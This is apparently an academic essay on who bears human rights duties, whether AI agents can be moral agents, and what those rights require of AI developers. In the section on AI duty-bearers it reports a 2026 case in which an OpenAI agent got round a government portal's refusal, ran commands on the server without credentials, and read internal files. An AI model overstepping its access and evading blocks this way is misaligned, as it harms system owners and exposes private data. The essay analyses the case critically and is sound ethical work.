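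Wenar gives the duty to whoever "can most easily avert the harm", provided the burden isn't excessive. Usually this means people look after themselves. If they can't, responsibility passes to their family, then their community, then their government and finally other countries. He explains social roles in the same way. We have firefighters because it is easier for trained people to put out fires while others pay for their equipment.

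Capriati objects that families, communities and countries differ greatly in wealth, so a starving child's parents may be the people nearest to her and also the ones who would find it hardest to feed her. Wenar could accept this, because his principle would then pass responsibility to someone richer. If existing institutions assign responsibility to people other than those who could most easily meet it, that would count against the institutions rather than the principle.

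Her other objections are more serious. The person who could help most easily may not help most effectively, which matters because rights are supposed to protect the right-holder. Looking for a single best-placed agent also overlooks what many people can do together. If a treatment costs $1,000, one rich person may be better placed to pay for it than any other individual, but a thousand people giving $1 each would hardly notice the cost. Wenar would need to count groups as agents, and some of those groups would contain nearly everyone.

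Many lawyers would assign human rights duties only to states. In *The Bearers of Human Rights Duties and Responsibilities for Human Rights* (2015), Besson defends a version of this view that also assigns duties to international institutions with jurisdiction over people, such as the European Union. On her view, other agents have moral "responsibilities" for human rights. Limiting duties in this way makes it easier to identify whom a right-holder should complain to. Kahn objects that many governments can't provide everything in the Declaration. Capriati adds that if human rights are by definition claims on institutions, then parents who starve their child don't violate her human rights. That conclusion is hard to believe, though a defender of the institutional view can say that a state violates the child's rights if it fails to protect her.

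### Capriati's argument from interests

Capriati first argued in her Oxford thesis that the interests behind human rights create positive duties for everyone. She describes these interests as opportunities for the goods of life, because nobody can guarantee the goods themselves. Strangers can't make a lonely child's friends for her, for example, but they can make sure that she gets the chance to meet other children. The argument then has four steps:

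- These interests create positive duties, because people need others to provide some opportunities and not merely to leave them alone.
- Their value is objective, so every moral agent ought to recognise the reasons they give. Suppose a woman is regularly beaten in a society where nobody, including her, sees anything wrong with it. People there still have a reason to stop the beatings.
- Their value doesn't depend on who is judging it. Capriati asks us to imagine a world containing one person and nothing else. It would be bad for her to be in severe pain, even though nobody else exists to have any relationship with her.
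- If only some agents had the duties, something would have to pick them out. It can't be a personal relationship, such as being her brother, because the value doesn't depend on relationships. Nor can it be a general characteristic, such as being German or a teacher, because such characteristics exempt nobody from recognising the reasons. So every moral agent has the duties.

The weak point is the move from a reason that everyone should recognise to a duty that everyone has. Everyone can see that it would be good for the stranger in Tasioulas's example to get a kidney, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a spare one owes it to him. Capriati describes duties as very weighty moral reasons, which makes the step look small. On Tasioulas's account, a duty also excludes competing reasons and makes it fitting to blame people who breach it, so we need a further argument to get from the reason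 to the duty.

The fourth step also excludes too much. A general characteristic can affect who has a duty without affecting who should recognise a value. Someone who can't swim should recognise the value of a drowning man's life just as a lifeguard should, but only the lifeguard can have a duty to swim out to him. Capriati allows for this with her exception for acts that an agent can't perform, and she can say that the non-swimmer should still call for help. But once ability matters, she can't dismiss every general characteristic so quickly, because skill, wealth and having caused the danger might matter too.

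### Capriati's argument from negative duties

Capriati's other argument is that positive and negative duties both protect the interests behind human rights, often the same interest of the same person. We already accept that these interests are important enough to require everyone to refrain from certain acts. So those who think positive duties bind only some people, or nobody, must explain the difference.

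Capriati uses this argument in her article *The Universal Scope of Positive Duties Correlative to Human Rights* (2018), after defending a refined version of the claim in her doctoral thesis, *Human rights, interests and duties* (2016). It is more persuasive than the argument from interests because it starts from duties that nearly everyone accepts. But two duties that protect the same interest may not bind the same people. A judge's impartiality and a witness's honesty, for example, both protect a defendant's interest in a fair trial, but they are duties of different people. The argument works only if Capriati can answer objections based on the proposed differences between acting and refraining.

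Some people think killing is worse than letting someone die. Capriati replies that this would show that negative duties are stronger, but not that fewer people have positive ones. You can have a duty to save a stranger even if your duty not to kill him is stronger.

O'Neill and Shue object that positive duties to everyone are not feasible. "Nobody can feed all the hungry", as O'Neill puts it, and people live too far apart in space and time to reach one another. Capriati answers that helping someone directly is only one way to protect her interests. You can also enable others to act, as when educating mothers improves their children's health, or do something that helps only in combination with what others do. In the 2018 article, Capriati calls duties of this last kind aggregative, because we can understand them properly only by looking at the combined effect of what many people do or fail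 to do.

Suppose that training and paying enough nurses for the region would cost $20 million a year. No ordinary resident of the invented country could pay this, but a tax of $20 on each of its million inhabitants would cover it. People can also contribute different skills, as when researchers, doctors, nurses and office staff run a hospital that none of them could run alone. If contributing counts as fulfilling the duty, almost every agent can do something to fulfill it.

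This is a good answer to O'Neill's point about distance, but it changes what the duty is. In her thesis, Capriati says that duty-bearers must ensure that the interest is protected, not merely do something towards it. No taxpayer can ensure that the woman gets treatment. If half the country evades the tax, $20 from each of the others will hire only half the nurses, and they would have to pay $40 each to hire them all. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that people need not do more than their fair share because others do less. Peter Singer, who thinks we should prevent very bad things whenever we can do so without a comparable sacrifice, would expect them to pay the $40. Capriati's claim that everyone has a duty doesn't settle whether they must. Negative duties don't raise this problem, because your duty not to torture doesn't become more demanding if your neighbours start torturing people.

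Aggregation also raises a difficulty about who the taxpayer wrongs. On Tasioulas's account, a duty is owed to a person only if her interests alone make the positive case for it. One person's interest may well be enough to justify many people each contributing a little to help her. It is not enough when only the combined needs of thousands can justify the expense, as Cruft argued about hospitals. The nurses' pay comes to $400 for each of the region's 50,000 people, so we can plausibly treat it as owed to each of them. A hospital that costs nearly as much for one patient as for ten thousand is harder to divide. Some aggregative duties may therefore fall on everyone but be owed to nobody in particular.

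The remaining objection is that the duty is too burdensome. Capriati doesn't think a burden can cancel a duty, but she accepts that her claim would matter little if the burden nearly always outweighed the duty. She replies that people underestimate how burdensome it is to refrain from harm. Individual acts such as buying clothes made in sweatshops, taking flights and eating factory-farmed meat do little damage, but together they do a great deal. Lichtenberg argues that negative duties may require us to change everyday habits, and even to find out which of them do harm.

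This narrows the difference between the two kinds of duty, though partly by making negative duties look more demanding, and it doesn't show that positive duties demand little. Capriati's stronger point is that we should compare the burden of refraining with the burden of one person's share of helping, such as the $20, rather than with the burden of helping everyone alone. Some shares will be much larger, but that is a reason to limit what people owe, not to deny that they owe anything.

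### What "every agent" must mean

"Agent" has to mean a moral agent, someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Capriati exempts people whose cognitive disabilities prevent this from the duties, and babies must be exempt too, though both groups still hold human rights. A body such as a health ministry can make decisions and carry them out, so it can plausibly have duties of its own. Companies may qualify in the same way. Whether machines qualify is a separate question.

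Humanity as a whole is not an agent in this sense, because it cannot make decisions. In the 2018 article, Capriati therefore rejects the view that humanity bears the duties collectively. The philosopher Virginia Held has argued that even an unorganised group can be responsible when it is obvious what its members should do together, as when several bystanders could lift a fallen beam off a trapped man. Capriati agrees with the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith that in such cases each individual has a duty to respond to what the others are doing.

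Each of Shue's duties also binds every agent in a different sense. Everyone owes it to every human being not to deprive them. Protecting and aiding people requires each agent to do a share, which includes supporting institutions that assign particular tasks to particular people. A nurse assigned to treat the woman owes her things that other residents don't. If the nurse is ill or the service collapses, others may have to step in, as Wenar suggests.

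The size of the share depends on what someone can do at reasonable cost. Ashford thinks the duty to provide subsistence falls on everyone who can fulfil it at such a cost. Capriati regards this limit as an unwarranted assumption. But if recurring costs limit the duty itself, as Tasioulas thinks, Ashford's version is better. A person who can barely feed her own children may then have no duty to contribute money, though she still has a duty not to steal the clinic's medicine.

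In the region with one nurse, a nurse who refuses to see the woman because he dislikes her family wrongs her. So do officials who had the money to train more nurses and spent it on a palace. A taxpayer who evades $20 in tax fails to do his share, even though $20 would not have hired anyone. A subsistence farmer on another continent, who has never heard of the region, must not harm the woman and should support fair institutions where he can. Capriati's claim about "every agent" would be false if it meant that the farmer owed her a nurse.

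## Can an AI system itself have such a duty?

If human rights duties fall on every moral agent, as Capriati thinks, we need to know whether an AI system can be a moral agent. Some systems, known as AI agents, now carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and they can also sensibly explain why some ways of doing a task would be wrong.

In June 2026 one such agent broke into an Australian government website. It was researching medical spending and ran inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of some internal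 files, listed others and created a small test file. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had refused the agent, but the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The break-in mainly affected staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, and researchers who lost access when the agency took it offline. A government agency's control over its own computers isn't a human right, so the break-in may not have violated one. But suppose the files had included the medical history of a patient, Ruth. Her interest in privacy plausibly grounds a duty on others not to read it without permission. Would the agent have breached that duty?

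### What the three marks would require

On Tasioulas's account, duties are categorical, meaning they bind an agent whatever it wants, so an AI system with no wants could still have one. But it would have to be able to recognise the duty apart from its instructions. If a developer told an agent never to open private files and later deleted that instruction, the duty not to read Ruth's file would remain. An agent that had this duty would need some way of seeing that reading the file is wrong even when nobody has forbidden it.

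Duties are also exclusionary, meaning they remove some competing reasons from consideration. An agent that gives 15 points to finding an answer and subtracts 10 for getting round a block will get round the block. If the developer raises the penalty to 1,000, the agent will stay out, but a large enough reward would still outweigh the penalty. An agent that treated Ruth's privacy as a duty would leave the usefulness of her file out of the calculation. A developer could instead add a separate program that stops the agent from opening private files. This would protect Ruth just as well, but the agent itself would not have excluded any reasons from its decision.

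The third mark, blame, involves the victim's resentment and the wrongdoer's guilt and amends. It is unclear whether an AI agent can feel anything, and it has no money of its own to compensate Ruth. It is also unclear whether she should resent the agent's run in June, the model behind it or every later copy of the model, since the run was over long before OpenAI noticed the break-in in August.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment in which people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree. Those reactions could be mistaken. But if duties are just very weighty moral reasons, as Capriati thinks, an AI system might have them even if nobody could fittingly blame it, though Tasioulas's account sets stricter conditions for having a duty.

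### The system as an instrument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible for anything because they can't commit themselves to an action. An agent can do that only if its thoughts mean something to the agent itself and it can regard an action as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. Randomness can produce different answers to the same question, but a random pick isn't a choice the model can commit itself to. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

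Tasioulas reaches a similar conclusion about present systems in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, where he says that no known or realistically foreseeable system comes close to the human ability to deliberate about ultimate goals. He was writing when most progress was in systems for single tasks, such as translation, so his forecast may need revising. He also thinks moral norms apply to how a machine operates, whatever its designer intended. Someone who sees machines as instruments can accept this, since we have standards for brakes without thinking that brakes have duties.

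The law is mostly consistent with this view. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents in the common law's sense, and quotes a description of computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

On this position, OpenAI would have wronged Ruth, because it let an agent without the usual safeguards act on other people's websites. An apology from the agent for the real break-in would have seemed absurd, but the company did apologise. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, "We should have handled our responsibilities better", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

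Keshet's argument is weakest where it infers what a model lacks from how it works. A description of neurons firing also leaves out choice and commitment, but people still make choices and commitments. He therefore needs a separate reason to think that a model's states mean nothing to the model, and he relies on an old argument that symbols can't acquire meaning without some contact with the world. That argument is less convincing for an agent that sends a command to a server, is refused, and tries another route, although the refusal also reaches the agent as text.

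*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a system has free will if it acts intentionally, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, but that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking. So one can deny that systems are responsible without denying that they act. The Medicare agent might have chosen to get round the block and still be no more blameworthy than a fox that gets into a henhouse. This seems a better defence of the first position than Keshet's, but it gives up the part of the original idea that treats a system as someone's instrument, because a fox isn't one.

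The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed calling such systems moral agents anyway, and separating moral agency from responsibility. They thought we could still censure a system that misbehaves. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rejects this proposal, seeing little value in calling flies moral agents or in saying we attribute responsibility to them when we swat them. The objection seems decisive for human rights, because Ruth would have no one to complain to if nobody were responsible for breaching the duty.

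A further objection is that sometimes no human is at fault. If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and an agent had opened Ruth's file anyway, on the first position nobody wronged her. But this is also true when well-maintained brakes fail, and a company can owe compensation for an accident without having wronged anyone.

### Acting on moral reasons without consciousness

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler thinks this takes four capacities: to act intentionally, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to understand them. She argues that none of them requires consciousness, meaning felt experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything. A being that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to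 stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to work out its obligations.

She imagines a being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. It harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She can't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, agree that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it.

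Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a similar view from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person has a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. For Rawls, a sense of justice includes acting from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which distinguishes committed citizens from those who obey only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that the difference lies in whether someone would keep to the principles if circumstances changed, and that a system without feelings could pass this test. Researchers could simulate a vote many times, with the system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it respected other people's rights each time. Nobody can run this experiment on a human, and Kant doubted that we can be certain even of our own motives.

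The test may be too easy to pass. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that several mechanisms could serve as a motive, including training, written principles and a monitor that intercepts forbidden actions. A monitor that checks commands against a list would make the agent reliable, but it is hard to see how the agent would be acting from a principle. They could reply that the monitor is part of the system, as a conscience is part of a person. That is more plausible if the monitor can recognise why an unfamiliar action is wrong. Test results would also be harder to trust if the system could tell when it was being tested.

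The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough. She admits that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being understands morality without being conscious. She also accepts that her argument won't convince philosophers who base responsibility on emotions.

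This is a problem for anyone who combines her view with Tasioulas's, since he says a wrongdoer ought to feel guilt. One could say that guilt is just recognising a wrong and setting out to repair it. We already treat companies in a similar way, though they have no feelings of their own. But a company has members who can feel guilty about what it did, and an AI agent has no such members.

Neither Semler nor Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that present systems qualify. One reason for doubt, mentioned in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint of its own. So in the June 2026 case, the second position, like the first, implies that OpenAI would have wronged Ruth and the agent would not. The break-in alone doesn't prove that the agent lacks moral agency. Semler points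 out that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and the same might be true of an AI agent. The question is whether the agent could have recognised the refusal as a reason to stop.

If a later agent could do so, both the agent and the company might wrong Ruth. If a nurse reads a patient's notes out of curiosity and the hospital left them where anyone could look, both can wrong the patient, and the nurse's guilt doesn't reduce the hospital's.

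### Building systems to act as if bound

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to refuse to act illegally, even on a user's orders. The legal system did something comparable when it began to treat corporations as persons. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which criticises the proposal, explains that these agents would have legal duties without the rights of legal persons. Nobody has to decide whether AI agents are moral agents before giving them such duties. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly observes that whatever status the law gives AI agents, their conduct will either comply with the law or violate it.

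Such an agent would behave as though it had a duty with the first two marks. It would refuse to use an illegal method regardless of what its user wanted, and it wouldn't weigh the illegality against the usefulness of the result. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is achievable because leading AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so nobody has to translate the law into computer code.

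They think the case is strongest for agents that work for governments, since officials often have legal immunity and suing them afterwards achieves little. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add cases in which an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent command, so holding the person who gave the command fully responsible would be unjust. The Medicare break-in fits this description fairly well, since the agent's task was only to find out about spending. But the company that ran the agent had also built it, so the company had less of an excuse than an ordinary user would.

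One objection is technical. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that developers can make illegal conduct rarer but can't make it impossible, the way a programmer can block a command, because the behaviour of trained systems doesn't reduce to fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that a system might learn to follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It also suggests that systems might "accept" the law as a standard for their own conduct, rather than only try to avoid sanctions. But accepting a standard looks a lot like acting on a reason, which brings back the question the third position was supposed to avoid.

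For human rights, the more serious objection is that the law may be unjust. If a country barred a minority from its hospitals, an agent that simply followed the law would help keep them out. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law is an incomplete guide to morality. They prefer it to a developer's own values partly because democratic lawmaking is more legitimate, but that reason is weak where the excluded minority has no vote.

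It seems better to build agents to act as if they too were bound by human rights, at least by the clear negative duties, such as the duties not to help with torture or open private medical records. The workshop's participants worried that agents might enforce every minor law perfectly, which people tend to resent even when they approve of the law. That is much less of a worry with these duties, since people don't need leeway to torture.

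The law doesn't yet treat AI agents this way. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the break-in had breached any law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If the proposal had been in force, Ruth could have said the agent broke a legal duty. Her moral complaint would still be against OpenAI, for running an agent it hadn't built to stop when a website refused it.

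### If the question stays open

Some of what went wrong doesn't depend on the agent's status. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that people had been thinking of it as "a technical situation". If the agent had read Ruth's file, she would have gone that long without a warning that the company could have given her, and human beings would have been responsible for that.

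On all three positions, Ruth's moral complaint about the break-in would be against OpenAI. The second position would also count the agent as a wrongdoer, but only if the agent could act on moral reasons, and the company would still owe her just as much. Doubts about the agent's status therefore don't reduce what the company owes, though the company might still benefit from them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes a study of publicised AI failures in which people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it, when the failure involved a moral violation. Calling an agent "rogue", as KBC's report does, probably encourages this tendency to blame the AI.

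Treating an AI system as a duty-bearer when it is only an instrument is worse for the people whom human rights protect than treating a real moral agent as an instrument. In the first case, Ruth may direct her complaint at something that can't answer it, and the company may pay less than it should. In the second, one wrongdoer escapes blame, but Ruth can still get an apology and compensation from the company. This is a good reason to hold people and companies answerable for what their agents do, while building the agents to act as if they had the duty themselves.

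It also limits which tasks institutions can hand over. In the region with one nurse for 50,000 people, the government might use an AI system to decide who gets treatment first. The system might decide well, but a patient it unfairly passed over would still need some person or body that owed her a fair decision. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that even if machines are genuine moral agents, some decisions should stay with human beings, because those decisions involve relationships or forms of responsibility that require more than moral agency.

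Leaving the question open could wrong the systems themselves if some of them became persons. Such systems wouldn't have human rights, which belong to human beings, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think they would have moral claims of their own. They expect a system to acquire the capacities of a person only if developers deliberately design it to, and they want AI companies and states to decide openly whether to build one.

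## What do these rights ask of AI developers?

OpenAI would have wronged Ruth in a simple way, because it ran the agent that opened her file. Developers are usually further from the people their systems affect. For example, a company might sell a hospital access to a model that the hospital uses to decide which patients to see first, and never learn the patients' names. Some rights also require someone to provide a service, so we need to know whether a company must provide it when a government doesn't.

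### Duties that don't depend on what others do

*Human rights and assigned duties*, a paper about corporations, distinguishes unconditional duties from conditional ones. Unconditional duties bind every agent, however others behave. Under these duties, a company must not directly violate anyone's rights. It also must not undermine the arrangements that assign tasks to different agents, for example by evading tax or bribing officials. Conditional duties belong to the agents assigned those tasks, and if those agents fail, others acquire back-up duties.

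The duty not to violate rights forbids an AI developer from training a model on Ruth's medical history without permission. It also forbids selling a police force a system for tracking dissidents if the developer knows that the police torture the dissidents they find. Although the developer hasn't tortured anyone, a duty not to torture seems to rule out knowingly supplying torturers.

A company that hid a dangerous fault from a safety inspector would undermine the inspector's work of protecting people's rights. OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the break-in is a less clear case. A company may need time to establish the facts, but an agency can't warn patients about a break-in it doesn't know about.

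Because these duties are unconditional, a company can't excuse a breach by pointing to its competitors' misconduct. Suppose a developer could finish a model three months earlier by using stolen medical records, and a careless rival is going to use them anyway. Tasioulas rejects the kind of maximising argument the developer might make, that patients will be better off if the more careful company wins.

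Competition is harder to dismiss when the issue is risk. Almost any useful system might help someone violate a right, so the developer's duty is to take reasonable precautions, and what is reasonable depends partly on cost. A developer that spends $2 million on a test may also lose customers to a rival that skips it. But that extra cost exists only because the rival has failed to do its part, so it seems fairer to ask what the test would cost if every developer ran it. If meeting that standard would put careful companies out of business, governments have a strong reason to require the test of everyone.

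United Nations policy has also separated the two kinds of duty. Valentini's *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations* describes draft norms of 2003 that would have required companies to promote and protect human rights as well as respect them. Businesses and governments objected, and the norms never became binding. Under the later Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, companies should avoid infringing rights and address the harms they are involved in.

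Even this narrower responsibility takes work. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) stresses that good intentions aren't enough, and that developers have to make an informed effort to find out how a technology will affect people and then keep reviewing it.

In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applied the Guiding Principles to governments and businesses that buy AI systems but don't develop them. It added that the responsibility to respect human rights covers every stage of a system's life. So if a hospital's use of an AI system leads to an unfair decision, neither the hospital nor the developer can excuse itself by blaming the other.

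### When a government fails

Suppose the government responsible for the region with one nurse collapses. A rich AI company could easily pay for clinics there. If back-up duties fall on whoever can help, the company might seem to owe the residents a health service.

Valentini argues that being able to help isn't enough to give someone a human rights duty. She works with the political view, on which people hold human rights against political agents such as states, and she aims only to show that this view can explain why some companies have human rights duties. Bill Gates, for example, might be able to provide food, shelter and sanitation for a small village in a developing country. We wouldn't usually call him a human rights violator for not doing so, but we would probably say it of a government that could provide these things and neglected the village. A government claims authority over the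 villagers and expects outsiders not to interfere, and it can justify these privileges only by securing the villagers' human rights.

Some companies have similar privileges where the state is weak. A factory may set the rules for people who work there 16 hours a day and punish those who disobey, with no official able to intervene. Valentini concludes that such a company has human rights duties to its workers much as a state does to its citizens. One objection is that the workers chose the job. She replies that Mario, an Italian who becomes a Canadian citizen because he loves Canadian nature, still has human rights against Canada even though he chose to live under its authority. Besides, many people take factory jobs only because the alternative is hunger.

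On her account, the company's duties are proportional to its authority. They cover matters it controls, such as working conditions, safety and pollution, but don't require it to become the local provider of housing and schools. It also doesn't have to protect and fulfil rights to the point of becoming commercially unviable. No company is forced to operate where the state is weak.

Most users of an AI assistant aren't under the developer's authority in this sense. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash can stop using it, and her government can regulate OpenAI. Valentini's argument applies better to people who label training data for a developer in a country without working labour inspectors. It could also apply to the patients in the region if, after the government collapsed, a company's system decided who saw the nurse and nobody could overrule the company. The company would plausibly owe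 them fair decisions and a way to correct mistakes, but it wouldn't owe them a hospital.

A pluralist doesn't need this argument to show that developers have duties. Valentini notes that on the orthodox view, people hold human rights against "every capable agent (individual or corporate)". The developer that knowingly supplies the police would therefore breach a duty to the victims even though it has no authority over them. On the political view, the government would violate the victims' rights and the developer would be complicit, which seems to understate what the developer did.

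But Valentini's argument does help explain why one company should do more than another with just as much money, which the pluralist account leaves vague. A company that controls who gets treated can't regard fair treatment as charity, while a company with no role in the region has a weaker duty, which it shares with everyone else who can afford to help. Valentini compares this weaker duty to that of neighbours when parents neglect a child. The neighbours should help if the burden is reasonable, but nobody expects them to do everything a parent would.

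### What determines a developer's share?

Suppose a health ministry uses a developer's system to rank 10,000 patients by urgency. The developer trained the system on very few records from speakers of a minority language, so it ranks 400 of these speakers too low, and they wait too long for care. The developer's share of the responsibility for these delays depends on several things.

It matters who caused the harm. The developer chose the data, the ministry chose the system, and hospital staff followed the ranking. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, calls this a problem of "many hands", which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. This is partly because of a lack of evidence, and it doesn't mean that nobody did wrong. The developer, the ministry and the staff may each owe the patients something. The developer would owe less if the ministry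 had changed the ranking to put its own supporters first.

It also matters who could have prevented the harm. Only the developer could retrain the model, but the ministry could have compared waiting times across languages without knowing how the model works. Each should have made the checks it could.

If the developer knew about the fault and sold the system anyway, it has no excuse. If it didn't know, we need to ask whether reasonable effort would have revealed the fault. Shany thinks compensation should depend on how predictable the harm was and what a company did to prevent it. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest one reason developers miss such harms, citing a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software that found little discussion of why the bias was harmful or whom it harmed. A developer could know that its system makes more errors in one language and never ask how those errors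 affect the patients.

Cost can limit what a developer owes, but it barely matters here. If the missing records would have cost $100,000 to collect, that is $250 for each patient who waited too long. Valentini's limit on unviable duties should not protect a company that violates rights either, since she applies it to the duties to protect and fulfil rights. For example, a company that could survive only by selling stolen medical records would have no claim to stay in business.

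The back-up duties depend more than the others on what the state already does. If a regulator tests every medical system and inspects the hospitals that use them, the developer can leave much of the checking to the regulator. If there is no regulator, the developer has a stronger duty to check how the ministry uses the system, because nobody else will. But the lack of a regulator doesn't make the developer responsible for the shortage of nurses.

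Following the law isn't always enough either. The UN Working Group points out that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems within the EU but allows companies to export them. People in other countries have the same human rights, so if a system is banned because it violates those rights, a company that sells it abroad will probably violate them too.

### Should AI respect only negative rights?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, written while he was at the AI company DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) asks which principles developers should build into AI systems when people disagree about morality. He thinks human rights are a promising answer because people from many traditions accept them, each for their own reasons. But in his view, the negative rights that have wide support only rule out certain acts and give designers little guidance on which goals to pursue. Positive rights, such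 as rights to health care and education, would give more guidance but have much less support.

Gabriel also notes that human rights doctrine mainly concerns the relationship between states and individuals, so what it requires of artificial agents is unclear. Shue thought that human rights should protect people against "standard threats", and Gabriel points out that these can change. If digital technology creates new standard threats, people may be owed protections they have never claimed from a state.

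Tasioulas argues that whether a right exists doesn't depend on how many people support it, so a developer can't ignore the right to health just because some people reject it. But the trade-off becomes less severe if we ask about duties instead of rights. However many other goals a developer has, it should never build a system to deny people the health care they have a right to. Its positive duties are more limited. It might have to make a medical assistant work in a language that few of its customers speak, if it could do so cheaply and nobody else would, but it wouldn't have to make health care its main business.

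According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, states often have the primary duties, individuals must not violate rights, and companies must identify, prevent and reduce risks to those rights. They add that these responsibilities extend to people who work in technology companies. An engineer who discovers that the ranking system puts minority patients last therefore can't assume that the problem is only the company's concern.

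They think respecting human rights is necessary for designing AI ethically but not sufficient. This is a sensible limit, and a pluralist should welcome it, since many harms to basic interests don't violate any right.

### New rights for an age of AI

Some philosophers and lawyers think that existing lists of human rights need additions. Tasioulas has a project on this with Schmidt Sciences, which made him an AI2050 fellow in 2022. According to *John Tasioulas* (Schmidt Sciences), he plans to propose new human rights, write guidelines to help developers apply them, and explore how AI could improve democratic deliberation in support of these rights.

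Shany's white paper of 2025 proposes seven rights for an international AI bill of human rights:

- access to AI systems
- protection of privacy against harmful uses of AI
- freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness
- transparency and explanation
- freedom from algorithmic manipulation
- a human decision and contact with human beings
- accountability for harm that AI causes

Shany recommends starting with a non-binding document. He thinks nothing more is achievable for now, and that democratic bodies should help write any legally binding one. He also reports that many people who work on human rights are reluctant to add new ones because they fear "rights inflation".

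That worry applies to some of the seven more than others. The rights concerning privacy and bias mostly apply existing rights to new circumstances, and the right to accountability resembles the legal right to a remedy. Shany accepts this but thinks the existing rights are too general to guide companies. The right against manipulation is newer, since he finds no comprehensive right of this kind outside AI. It would also need limits, because an advertisement for a cheap product may manipulate people without doing them much harm.

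Whether people have a human right to access AI is perhaps the hardest question for a pluralist. In the region with one nurse, an assistant that gives reliable medical advice would serve everyone's interest in health. But it may be enough to say that people there have a right to health care, which an AI system's advice can help provide. If nurses were plentiful, people could get the same advice from them, and it would be odd to say that they still had a human right to an AI system.

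### Would a right to a human decision pass the four steps?

Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, considers whether people have a human right to have human beings make certain decisions about them. He suggests that this right could create a duty to let people opt out of an automated procedure, to let them appeal to a human being, or to keep machines from making certain decisions, whatever people prefer. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

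Let X be the chance to have a human make or review a decision that seriously affects you, such as a prison sentence or a refusal of disability benefit. The relevant historical setting is the present, because until recently humans were the only credible decision-makers.

At step 1, X has to serve an interest of every human being. Tasioulas gives three reasons to think that the process matters as well as the result:

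- People have an interest in understanding why someone decided against them, which also helps them challenge mistakes. An AI system can reach the right result for the wrong reason. One program distinguished wolves from huskies partly by whether there was snow in the picture.
- A human judge can take responsibility for a sentence. Tasioulas thinks that being judged by someone who is answerable for the decision is part of being respected as a rational agent.
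- There is a kind of solidarity between a judge and a defendant who share the same human capacities. A merciful sentence from a machine might be just as short, but it couldn't express sympathy from someone who shares the human condition.

The first reason is the most secure. Language models can now write fluent explanations, but Shany points out that an explanation should also be authentic, reflecting how the system actually reached its result. A newborn can't follow any explanation, but a parent can use one to challenge a decision on her behalf. The argument from answerability would be weaker if some AI systems became moral agents, as Semler thinks possible. Solidarity would still be missing, though it is harder to show that everyone has an interest in it. The arguments from answerability and solidarity also seem to depend as much on dignity as on interests.

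At step 2, the interest is clearly too weak to support duties about the timing of traffic lights, which Tasioulas suggests may be too trivial for the right to cover. It may well be strong enough in the case of a prison sentence. The same person can also have an interest in having a machine decide. Tasioulas reports a comparison of American asylum judges in which one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant due to appear before the stricter judge might reasonably prefer a consistent machine. A right to opt out of automated decisions, or to appeal them, leaves this choice to her.

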